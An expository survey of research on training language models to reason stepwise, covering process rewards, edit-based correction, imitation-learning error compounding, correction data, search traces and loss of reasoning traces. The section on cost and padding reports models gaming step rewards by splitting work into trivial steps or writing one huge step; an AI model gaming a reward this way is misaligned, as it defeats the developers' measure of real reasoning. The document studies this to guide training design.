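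Logical units are the best choice for solutions that people write, because the expert can number them while writing and no one has to guess later where each step begins and ends. A unit can be split again if it contains an operation that often goes wrong, such as factoring. Developers can ask a model to add headings to the solutions it writes. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) has the model label its work "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and doesn't divide the text at ordinary paragraphs or formulas. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives no step reward to an attempt without valid headings.

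Solutions in subjects other than mathematics may need to be divided differently. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that a line of algebra often corresponds to a step, but a line of code may make no sense without the lines around it. Judging every line of code adds noise, while judging only whole functions gives too little information.

### Correcting only the first faulty span

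A verdict identifies a wrong step but doesn't supply a correction. Yakovleva and colleagues supply corrections in a method they call edit-based training. The model attempts a problem, and an editor, which may be a program or another language model, finds the first fault and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until no faults remain. Training then raises the probability of only the replacements. The loss is −log π(y* | s), where s is the problem and the text up to the fault, y* is the replacement, and π(y* | s) is the probability the model gives y* after s. Replacements average fewer than two tokens.

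In the square-root example, the editor would change the 6 in "(x−6" to 9, and the model would probably finish the line with (x−2). If the model had given 9 a probability of 0.2, the loss would be 1.6, all from that token. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would also train the model to copy the wording of every other line.

Yakovleva and colleagues tested the method on instructions about how to reason, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or thinking in a particular language. These are the percentages for Qwen3-32B, with the last column showing olympiad-level problems solved when there was no such instruction:

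| Training | Followed the instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on whole edited attempts | 40 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's solutions | 92 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 60 |
| Edits only, fixed set | 87 | 57 |
| Edits only, renewed during training | 97 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows used the same edited attempts, so the rise from 40% to 87% comes mainly from changing where training applied the loss. The third row shows a risk of using demonstrations from a stronger source. Training the model to copy GPT-5's complete solutions taught it the instructions well but lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues suspect that GPT-5's way of reasoning didn't suit the smaller model.

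Missing commas are very different from false algebra, so the same gains may not appear there. A related method, Intervention Training, targets wrong steps in problem solving. As Yakovleva and colleagues describe it, the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. The model is then trained on the text up to and including that replacement. Expert solutions can therefore also be used to find errors in the model's own work.

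Both methods produce text that no longer contains the mistake. A model trained on the corrected factoring learns to write 9 instead of 6, but the text has no example of a solver noticing the 6 and going back. To train that behaviour, the editor has to correct the model's checks as well. Yakovleva and colleagues tried this by teaching a model to draft a response, review it against a requirement such as avoiding a forbidden word, and revise it. The editor fixed reviews that missed a violation. For prompts with a single requirement of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. However, the model flagged and revised only 18% of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, and 62% of those revisions worked. It repaired about one faulty draft in nine, mostly because its reviews missed the violations in most of the drafts.

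### Cost, padding and disagreement

The most obvious objection to step labels is their expense, since human labellers have to understand the mathematics and continuations use a lot of computing. A developer can reduce the expense by searching for the first error or by labelling only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes labelling every kth step as a middle course between judging every step and judging only the answer. If each label covers all the work so far, labels after steps 3 and 6 of the false solution would narrow the error to steps 4 to 6. That may be enough to choose which solutions a person should read.

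A more serious objection is that step rewards can change how a model divides its work. If the score is the average over steps, a solution with one wrong step scores 0.67 when it has three steps and 0.86 when it has seven, so a model can raise its score by adding trivial steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when 40% of the reward came from this average, the model broke simple operations into needless steps. With a different formula, the model put whole solutions into a single step and scored 1 out of 1. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports a model that learned to write one enormous step, and found that the process reward model gave high scores to meaningless steps.

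One way to avoid the bias of averaging is to score a solution by its worst step. Trivial steps can raise an average but not a minimum, and a false factoring lowers the minimum equally whether the solution has three steps or seven. Multiplying the step scores, another common rule, penalizes detailed solutions instead. If each step has a 0.95 chance of being right, a three-step solution scores 0.86 and a seven-step solution scores 0.70. Using the minimum still doesn't stop a model from writing one huge step, which is a reason to require step boundaries as well.

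*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* discourages padding by rewarding a step only if it makes the model more confident of the correct answer. This removes the benefit of repetition, but it could also discourage checking. If the model is already confident that the answer is 9, substituting 9 to check it adds no confidence, so the check is not rewarded.

Even when the step boundaries are fixed, people also disagree about whether a step is correct. Uesato and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their data because labellers disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. When the model that imitated human solutions reached the right answer, both raters found an error in 4.8% of its solutions, and at least one rater did in 18%. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried automatic verdicts from language models and from fixed rules,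 with sentences, line breaks and explicit tags as boundaries, but none of the resulting rewards helped.

That failure came from reinforcement learning on logic and linear algebra, whereas Math-Shepherd's step rewards improved results on school and competition problems, so the outcome seems to depend on the task. Before paying for thousands of labels, a buyer can at least test whether they are consistent by having two people label the same 50 solutions, with the steps already numbered and a written rule for labelling the steps after an error. If the two often disagree about where the first error is, the rule needs revising. Some of the 50 should be correct solutions with the check removed, to see whether either labeller notices the omission.

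## Training on correct solutions only

The simplest way to use correct expert solutions is to fine-tune a model on them unchanged, without step labels. The model then learns to predict only lines that follow from correct lines. In use, it continues from its own text, which sometimes contains a mistake. If it has written x + 7 = x² − 25, for example, it must continue from an equation that no expert solution contains, and fine-tuning gave it no example of what to do next.

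### How errors compound

Researchers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, which trains robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and the task has T steps. Then

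cost to the learner ≤ cost to the expert + T²ε

where each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability of about ε. The mistake can lead to situations that the training data never covered, where the learner may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the damage.

This is a worst case, but some tasks do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. The expected number of mistakes is

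T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.02 and 30 steps, that comes to about 6.5 mistakes. If someone replaced each wrong output with the right one before the next prediction, as happens in training, the same program would make 0.6 mistakes.

### What it is worth to catch an error

Repairing errors can make a model more likely to succeed on a long solution. If a solution has 30 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.98, the chance of making no errors is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the model catches and repairs 70% of its errors, only 0.6% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.994³⁰, or about 83%. To do as well without repairs, the model would have to get 99.4% of steps right the first time.

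*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions behind the first figure, which are that each step has the same, independent chance p of being right and that the model never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, the chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and about 115 when p is 0.994.

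Their experiments suggest that the first assumption is too optimistic. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 more than half the time. Sinha and colleagues then edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer did not.

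Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more errors after a history full of errors. The effect probably depends on how much work each step takes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could accurately keep a written counter that went up by one each turn, a task that required no list to consult and no two-digit addition.

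### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

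The method did better than earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

The guarantee also improves, with the extra penalty now at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the task, T. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

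Written mathematics is well suited to expert correction because a solver can always go back to an earlier line. An expert who receives a model's partial solution ending in x + 7 = x² − 25 can write "the square of x − 5 has a middle term" and continue from the corrected line. The buyer gets a correction for a mistake that this model makes. But the expert has to stay available for several rounds, and a different model may make different mistakes.

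### Learning the conclusion without the check

Clean solutions can also do harm when the model has made no mistake. The expert's four lines go straight from the factors to x = 9, so the model may learn to discard 2 without checking it.

The model could in principle learn to carry out the test internally, but "keep the larger candidate" fits the training data equally well and is probably easier to learn. For every equation of the form √(x+a) = x−b with a and b positive, the larger candidate is the correct one. Training on thousands of solutions to such equations would therefore never penalise the shortcut, and neither would evaluating the model on them. The shortcut fails on √(x+7) = 5−x, where the smaller candidate is correct, so a buyer should also ask for training solutions to equations like that one, with the test written out.

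Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that imitating experts directly works poorly because expert solutions contain omissions like this and lack backtracking. They argue that a model that has already learned to reason at length learns from such solutions to cut its reasoning short.

Researchers have proposed showing the model an expert's solution, having it write a fuller version in its own way, and then training it on that version. They used fewer than 1,000 expert solutions for each model. One set covered 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and another contained 669 olympiad proofs. They report gains of up to 31% in the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts.

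The rewriting introduced two faults. With the expert's solution in view, the model sometimes forced a derivation to reach the known result. Reasoning models also corrected themselves less often, because they had little need to check. Mendes and colleagues therefore let a copy of the model that couldn't see the solution propose each token. If the proposed token looked too unlikely, a copy that could see the solution supplied one instead. During training, they also penalised the model for resembling a version that saw only the expert's intermediate results. These faults are worth looking for whenever a model expands expert solutions, since a longer solution can still contain no real check.

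Some experts, such as chess engines, give their actions without any reasons. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a model propose reasoning for each recorded action and keep the proposals that make the action more probable. They report that, in a robotics test, this generalises better than copying the actions alone. But the filter can't distinguish a good reason from a bad one that happens to favour the same action, such as "keep the larger candidate", which also makes "x = 9" more probable.

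### A proof that clean paths don't teach retreat

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that a simple model trained only on ideal solutions doesn't learn to backtrack efficiently. They represent a problem as a maze in which a path leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" (pairs of points joined by L parallel edges) that ends in a leaf. One leaf is the target, but the model's choices don't depend on which one. If the model reaches a wrong leaf, it has to go back to the fork and try again.

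The model's next move depends only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction it was going. Pre-training teaches it the map, so at first it is equally likely to take any edge at each point, including the one it arrived by. Fine-tuning then uses only shortest paths from the start to a target, which contain no backward moves. This raises the probability of continuing forwards to 1 but doesn't change the model's probabilities when it is heading backwards.

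Suppose L is 5 and the model is on its way back from a wrong leaf. After crossing a diamond, it has one edge that continues towards the fork and five that lead forwards across the same diamond. It takes the right one with probability 1/6. If it takes any of the others, fine-tuning makes it go forwards all the way to the dead end.

The expected search time is of order W·L^K. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each move, it is of order W·K. With W = K = 3 and L = 5, these expressions equal 375 and 9, but they describe how the times scale, not the number of moves. The recurrence in Wei and Kim's proof gives an average of about 1,580 moves to get from a wrong leaf back to the fork in this maze, compared with 7 for a model that keeps going backwards. In their simulation with W = K = 15, the reward-trained model needed about 900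 moves, or 4WK, to find the target.

Reinforcement learning succeeds here because the model trains on its own attempts, which include wrong branches and inefficient backtracking, so training can change how it backtracks. Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning a fresh model on the reward-trained model's paths, including the detours, reduces its search time to order W·K. The same loss therefore teaches efficient backtracking when the demonstrations contain it, so imitation is not the cause of the failure in this maze.

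A separate program can make up for part of the missing skill by stopping the fine-tuned model from crossing any edge twice in the same direction. The model's search time then falls to order W·K·L, which is 45 in the small maze.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. The model is a table of probabilities with no memory beyond its last move. Pre-training has fitted it to the map almost perfectly, the training runs to convergence, and the reinforcement learning uses only the sign of each gradient. Wei and Kim's experiments use the same kind of maze, not a language model.

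The lack of memory in the maze matters most when applying the result to language models. A language model can reread its earlier lines and see what it has already tried. It also uses the same parameters for all its text, so fine-tuning on clean solutions might strengthen or weaken its behaviour after a mistake, whereas in the maze that behaviour can't change. The model may even detect an error internally without acting on it. Only a narrower point applies to both: clean solutions contain no direct training in backtracking, so any skill at it has to come from somewhere else.

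### Missing steps or unfamiliar wording

Human solutions may also train models poorly because their wording is unfamiliar. Chandra and colleagues compared correct human solutions with ones written by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, and kept the model's right and wrong answers in separate training sets. They also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. These are the percentages of 500 competition problems that two smaller models solved after fine-tuning:

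| Training solutions | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 | 30 |
| Human, paraphrased by a model | 20 | 37 |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19 | 32 |
| Model-written, right final answer | 23 | 34 |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked slightly better than training on correct human solutions. The gap here is only about ten problems, and each score is the best the model reached at any point in training. The gap was much larger on grade-school problems, where the 2-billion-parameter model solved 29% after training on 594 human solutions and 40% after training on the same number of model-written solutions with wrong answers.

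A solution with a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Correctness still mattered when the source was the same. On a puzzle that involves making a target number from a few given ones, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% after training on solutions with wrong ones. When Chandra and colleagues deliberately filled solutions with false formulas and lemmas and trained the model only on these, its score on the competition problems fell to 8%, below the 12% it scored before any fine-tuning.

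Their explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training, the average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the model-written ones with right answers. A new idea can raise the loss, but so can an unusual phrase or layout. Much of the training on human text may therefore go toward matching its style.

Comparing human-written and model-written solutions can't separate the effect of style from that of missing steps, because a model's solutions may also be more explicit. The paraphrases are better evidence, because they were supposed to contain the same steps and still raised the scores by 3 and 7 points. But a paraphrase can easily make an implied step explicit. The paraphrases were also more predictable to the model being trained, but its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) fell only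 from 4.00 to 3.87, a small change to account for a gain of 7 points.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, also found an advantage for familiar text, though on very small tests. A reasoning model trained on 1,000 shortened traces of its own solved 15 and 16 problems in two competitions of 30 problems each. When trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, it solved 13 and 8. Another baseline trained on external traces solved 14 and 15, however, so the advantage may depend on how the external traces were prepared. Keeping only the model's correct traces gave 13 and 10, but that also cut the training set to 421 examples. The training was meant to shorten the model's reasoning, and all four trained versions did much worse on the first competition than the original model, which had solved 22 and 12.

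The two explanations call for different spending. If wording is the problem, a cheap automatic paraphrase is enough. If steps are missing, someone has to recover them. A buyer can compare them by preparing a few hundred solutions in four versions:

- the expert's original
- a paraphrase with no steps added
- the original with the missing steps added in the expert's own style
- a paraphrase with the missing steps added

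For the last line of the square-root example, the second version might read "So we have two factors, and the answer is x = 9", which sounds more like a model but still omits the test that rules out x = 2. The third might read "x = 9 or 2; 2 gives 3 ≠ −3; x = 9." An expert has to check that the paraphrases don't add the missing steps. The buyer then fine-tunes the same model on each version and compares the scores.

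### When the reasoning trace disappears

Many reasoning models write a reasoning trace between special markers before they answer. Experts' worked solutions normally have no separate trace, so fine-tuning on them can teach such a model to leave the trace out. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no marked trace. They then measured how often the models still produced a complete, non-empty trace.

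For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, that rate fell to 0% on chemistry questions while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so the training would have looked successful if judged by accuracy alone.

On grade-school mathematics, which wasn't part of the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid trace for 60% of the problems. It solved 98% of those and 80% of all the problems, so it solved only about half of the problems without a valid trace. Those problems may have been harder, but the pattern suggests that the model could still reason well and had become less likely to do so.

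The format of the training examples made a large difference. A third model, Llama-R1-8B, lost all its valid traces on chemistry when the fine-tuning examples left out the trace markers, but kept 71% when the examples contained an empty pair of markers. Qwen3-8B did better on mathematics without the markers, so neither format is safe in every case.

An easy precaution is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for leaving it empty. In most cases, this preserved far more of the traces. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini worked even better for some models but badly for Olmo-3-7B, which then produced valid traces for only 22% of the mathematics problems, mostly because it didn't finish its traces.

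Twist and colleagues measured only whether a trace was present and complete, not whether it contained any checking or affected the answer. They also tested each model on only 256 questions per subject. Still, a model that has stopped writing a trace no longer has the place where it would normally test x = 2 and reject it. A buyer who fine-tunes a reasoning model on expert solutions should count valid traces before and after training, in the new subject and at least one old one.

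## Adding mistakes and corrections to the training data

Training on solutions that include mistakes and corrections could give a model practice in recovering from errors, which clean solutions don't provide. But incorrect examples add little on average for human students, and a language model risks learning the mistake along with the correction. For example, training on "x + 7 = x² − 25. No, the square of x − 5 has a middle term" also teaches the model to write x² − 25. These examples also take up space in the training data that could hold more correct solutions.

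### Planting mistakes at a known rate

Ye and colleagues tested whether the benefits of correction data outweigh that drawback. They had a program write all the problems and solutions, so that they could be certain the mistakes were wrong and the corrections were right. Each problem describes linked quantities and asks for one of them. In one problem, the number of film studios in a school equals the sum of 17 daypacks and 13 messenger backpacks. Numbers wrap around at 23, so the sum is 7 instead of 30. The arithmetic is easy, but the order of the steps is hard to work out, because a solver can compute a quantity only after finding everything it depends on.

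Models most often go wrong on these problems by starting on a quantity too early, so the researchers added that mistake to the training data. Before each step, with a fixed probability, the program names a quantity that the solver can't compute yet and adds a marker that means "go back". It may repeat this before writing the correct step. At a rate of 50%, this produces an average of one false start per real step.

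They trained small models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. Mistakes take up room, so the models with higher error rates saw fewer problems. The scoring program checked every step as well as the answer, which ruled out lucky guesses. The last column shows problems that needed 23 operations, from models that had trained on problems with at most 15:

| Error rate in training | Average accuracy (%) | 23-operation problems (%) |
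|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 77.7 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 83.9 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 96.4 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 93.6 |

The averages include easy problems that every model solved, so they understate the benefit on hard ones.

The models trained on mistakes rarely made them. At an error rate of 20%, a model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. Ye and colleagues explain this by the probabilities at each step. Suppose two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong. At an error rate of 50%, each correct step has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step still picks a correct one. The 50% model went back two to four times per problem, but its solutions contained hardly any unnecessary calculations on the ordinary tests.

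This explanation depends on the mistakes varying. If an expert writes x² − 25 in half of the solutions that expand (x−5)², that mistake becomes as likely as the correct expansion, and the model may well write it. The protection also weakens when a developer generates text with more randomness, because the model then picks unlikely continuations more often.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

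When a model trained only on error-free solutions makes a mistake, its internal state already contains some sign of it. Ye and colleagues froze such a model and trained a very small addition to detect, from the model's internal state just after it named a quantity, whether that quantity was ready to compute. The detector was 99% accurate.

That figure covers all the quantities in a problem, and most of them are easy to classify. When the model had made a real mistake, the detector caught it only about 60% of the time. The smallest version also needed a quarter to half as much training text as the original training had used. A slightly larger version reached the same overall accuracy with 0.25% as much.

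Ye and colleagues suggest that the model writes wrong steps it can often detect because it has to choose among many candidates before naming a quantity, but only has to check one afterwards. Similarly, checking the factorisation (x−6)(x−3) by multiplying out is easier than finding the right pair of numbers.

Detection alone did little to improve results. The researchers let the detector interrupt the model and make it rewrite any suspect step, up to ten times per solution. On the 23-operation problems, accuracy rose from 78% to about 80%, compared with roughly 95% for the best model trained on corrections. Rewriting relies on chance to produce a better step, and a detector that misses many real mistakes leaves those steps unchanged.

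Teaching correction to a finished model was also hard. Ye and colleagues took models trained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on correction data with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes a model and trains small additions to some of its weights. When the correction data had a 20% error rate, the smallest additions lowered average accuracy from 91.8% to 85.2%, and the best-performing size reached only 92.9%. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, reached 96.9%, but it used as much text as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that correction data belongs in pre-training.

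That conclusion may be too strong for a buyer who starts from an ordinary open model. Ye and colleagues' models were trained on no corrections before fine-tuning, whereas a model trained on web text has probably been trained on some. Their fine-tuning also changed only some of the weights. Two experiments from 2026, described below, got better results from light fine-tuning of general-purpose models.

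### A cheap false start

Planting real mistakes requires knowing which steps would be wrong. Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs only a correct solution. The program copies the start of a later step, inserts it too early and adds the "go back" marker. For √(x+7) = x−5, that might give:

"x² − 11x + 18 = 0. Test the candidates... no, there are no candidates yet. Factorise first: (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0."

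At low rates, this worked about as well as the properly planted mistakes. Average accuracy was 94.1% at a rate of 5%, 95.5% at 10% and 95.1% at 20%, but it fell to 74.6% at 50%, far below the accuracy with clean data. Some of the retracted steps would have been valid where they appeared, so at a high rate the model probably learns to abandon valid steps.

The method teaches a solver not to skip ahead, which was the main mistake in these problems. It can't teach a solver to notice an incorrect expansion or factoring, because every inserted step comes from a correct solution.

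### Training on whole searches

A solver can easily undo a false start of a few words, but sometimes follows a whole line of work before finding that it leads nowhere. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of this kind of search. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. The player has to use every number, so 2 × 5 = 10 isn't enough. From there, the search adds 3 to get 13 and subtracts 3 to get 7, then backtracks. It tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 and 1, and backtracks again. It then finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A clean solution contains only those last two calculations.

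Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search strategies to produce 500,000 search records, about 57% of which reached the target. A model trained on these records solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for a model trained on 500,000 clean solutions for the same number of training updates. The messy, often unsuccessful searches were therefore better training material than the clean solutions, at least when each model had one attempt per problem.

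But in one attempt, the search model can try many combinations, while the clean model tries only one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by giving both models the same amount of computation. The clean model could then write several independent solutions, and it succeeded if any was right.

On Countdown, the clean model now did better than the search model. The search model had copied the search program's methods, including the inefficient ones, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program. The clean model found most of its correct solutions in fewer than ten attempts. The search model was also too wordy. When the researchers trained it on records that left out one intermediate step, it did about as well as the clean model. Mixing 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough for it to outperform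 the clean model.

On hard Sudoku puzzles, the search model performed best. Sudoku takes far more steps than Countdown, so starting over discards more good work. The Sudoku demonstrations were also better, since the program that produced them solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the Countdown problems.

The clean model's advantage on Countdown depends on a program that can identify a correct answer among several attempts. Checking is easy in both games, but a buyer who wants help with legal arguments or experimental designs may have no such program. Corrections are more useful for those tasks, if experts can supply reliable ones. Clean solutions may be enough where checking is easy and attempts are short.

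The amount of backtracking also has to suit the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracks in synthetic solutions used to prepare a 3-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. The preparation worked best when the number of backtracks matched the difficulty of the task, with harder tasks needing more.

### Mistakes that come to light later

In Ye and colleagues' data, the repair follows the mistake at once. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, studied mistakes that look fine until several steps later. Their method works like this:

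1. Fine-tune the model on correct solutions.
2. Let it continue from partway through a solution, while a checking program marks its steps.
3. Turn each failed branch into a training example that tells the model to return to the last sound step, with the reason for the failure.
4. Train on these examples together with the branches that succeeded, then repeat from an earlier point in the solution.

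One of their tests is a network of hidden paths. The model sees only the exits from its present position, so it can make a legal move and discover the dead end later. The others were small Sudoku puzzles and Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. These are the percentages solved after training on correct solutions only and after the full method:

| Task | Training problems | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
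|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden paths | 300 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 1,200 | 65 | 82 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest | 1,200 | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | 3,035 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

(The abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but the reported scores differ by 21.)

The full method adds successful branches as well as failed ones, so some of the gain may come from having more correct material. In Blocksworld, about a quarter of the test tasks were solved only by the model trained with failed branches, but it backtracked in only about one in nine of those successes, which supports this explanation. The hidden paths are better evidence for recovery, because even a skilled model can't identify their dead ends in advance.

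The experiment also shows why a correction should state what failed. When the model backtracks, the software deletes the abandoned branch from the model's text, so the model may repeat the mistake. Leaving a short note about the failed branch clearly improved the Sudoku scores. In a written solution, "6 and 3 have the wrong sum" serves as such a note.

### Using a model's real mistakes

In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built corrections from mistakes that models had made on logic problems. As a model reasoned, another model translated each step into formal logic, and a solver program tested whether it followed. If the step failed, the first model tried again. The researchers then joined the correct opening, the rejected step, a "go back" marker and the verified continuation into one training solution. They kept a rejected step only if everything before it matched the verified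 solution, so that each training solution had a clear point of return.

Some rejected steps were true but useless. In one problem, the model had to show that Sally is not bitter, and began by deriving that she is not opaque. It then went back and followed the premises that led to the answer. Experts make the same kind of correction when they abandon a valid calculation that isn't helping.

The training set had about 6,000 samples, including some with several corrections and some with none. Light fine-tuning raised average accuracy on eight sets of problems from 55% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 50% to 63% for Mistral-7B and from 66% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B.

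It is harder to say how much of this came from the corrections. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen without them, and its steps passed the solver's test less often. But they don't report that version's answer accuracy, so ordinary practice on verified solutions could explain much of the improvement in answers. Averaged across their sets of problems, the share of steps that failed verification also rose from 42% to 43% for Llama and from 38% to 46% for Mistral. If the count included steps that the models later retracted, that would account for some of the rise. Otherwise, the two models learned to reach better answers without reasoning more soundly.

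### Writing a correction sample

Suppose a solver of the square-root example factorises x² − 11x + 18 wrongly, as (x−6)(x−3). An expert could write this correction:

| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| x² − 11x + 18 = 0 | Last sound step |
| (x − 6)(x − 3) = 0 | Mistake |
| Multiply out to check: −6x − 3x = −9x, but the equation has −11x. | Detection |
| 6 and 3 have the right product but the wrong sum. Go back to x² − 11x + 18 = 0 and find two numbers with product 18 and sum 11. | Reason and return |
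| 9 and 2 work, so (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0, and x = 9 or x = 2. | Repair |
| Squaring can add false solutions, so test both in √(x+7) = x − 5. For 9, both sides are 4. For 2, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. So x = 9. | Final check |

The writer has four choices to make about samples like this one.

**Real or invented mistakes.** None of these experiments compared real mistakes with invented ones while keeping everything else equal. Real mistakes have the advantage that the model is likely to encounter them again, as when an expert corrects a learner's own attempts. A buyer can run the model on a few hundred problems, group its mistakes by type and ask experts to write corrections for the common ones. Invented mistakes are a reasonable way to fill gaps, but they should be ones a solver would plausibly make. Few solvers would factorise x² − 11x + 18 as (x−40)(x+3), so correcting that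 mistake teaches little.

**Immediate or delayed repair.** In the table, the solver catches the mistake on the next line. In a delayed version, the solver continues to "x = 6 or x = 3" and finds that both fail in the original equation. That doesn't prove there was a slip, because squaring could have produced two false solutions. So the solver tries 6 in the squared equation, x + 7 = (x−5)², and gets 13 on one side and 1 on the other. A false solution produced by squaring would satisfy this equation, as 2 does with 9 on both sides, so the failure of 6 means something went wrong after the squaring. The solver can now go back to the factoring.

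Delayed corrections take longer to write, but they teach the model to locate a mistake as well as notice it. A set of samples should include both immediate and delayed corrections, since a model trained only on immediate ones gets no practice in tracing a bad result back to its cause.

Developers can mask the mistake by leaving its tokens out of the loss. The model still gets "(x − 6)(x − 3) = 0" as context and learns to predict the check that follows, but it isn't trained to write the mistake. In the delayed version, the mask should also cover "x = 6 or x = 3", which follows from the wrong equation.

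Ye and colleagues found that masking made almost no difference in pre-training. At an error rate of 20%, average accuracy was 96.3% with masking and 96.2% without. Masking mattered much more in light fine-tuning, where the smallest additions gave 90.5% accuracy with it and 85.2% without. Hu and colleagues got good results without masking, so it isn't always necessary. Masking is easy if the writer marks where each mistake begins and ends. A buyer should ask for those marks even if the developer hasn't decided whether to use them.

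**How many solutions to leave clean.** Ye and colleagues set the rate of planted mistakes per step, so few long solutions have none. A ten-step solution has a 60% chance of containing no planted mistake at a rate of 5%, 11% at 20% and 0.1% at 50%. Accuracy kept rising with more mistakes, but only when every mistake was real and every repair was right. Beresnev and colleagues found that three passes through the failed branches instead of one usually lowered the number of puzzles solved, even though the model's backtracking became more accurate.

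None of these experiments establishes the best proportion of mistakes for expert-written solutions. About one mistake in ten steps is a cautious start, since both the planted mistakes and the easily generated false starts worked well at that rate. It would leave about half of seven-step solutions without mistakes. The buyer can then compare this mixture with mistake-free solutions alone, using equal amounts of text.

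### Checks that test nothing

A model can learn to use the language of correction without learning to correct mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, the model in Beresnev and colleagues' Blocksworld test backtracked about 114 times per task and solved none of the tasks. It could write the instruction to go back, but only about 5% of its returns went to the right place. Wei and Kim cite similar findings from models that work with images, where fine-tuning on demonstrations produced imitation reasoning with uninformative or false steps and made later reinforcement learning less effective. The quality of these first demonstrations therefore also matters when models learn correction from reward.

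Experts can also write checks that don't test anything, such as "Wait, let me check. Yes, x = 9 is correct." An editor can find these by replacing the right value with a wrong one. "Let me check. Yes, x = 2 is correct" reads just as smoothly, so the original sentence didn't test the answer. "For 9, both sides are 4" does test it, because the statement becomes false when the editor changes 9 to 2 and the sides become 3 and −3.

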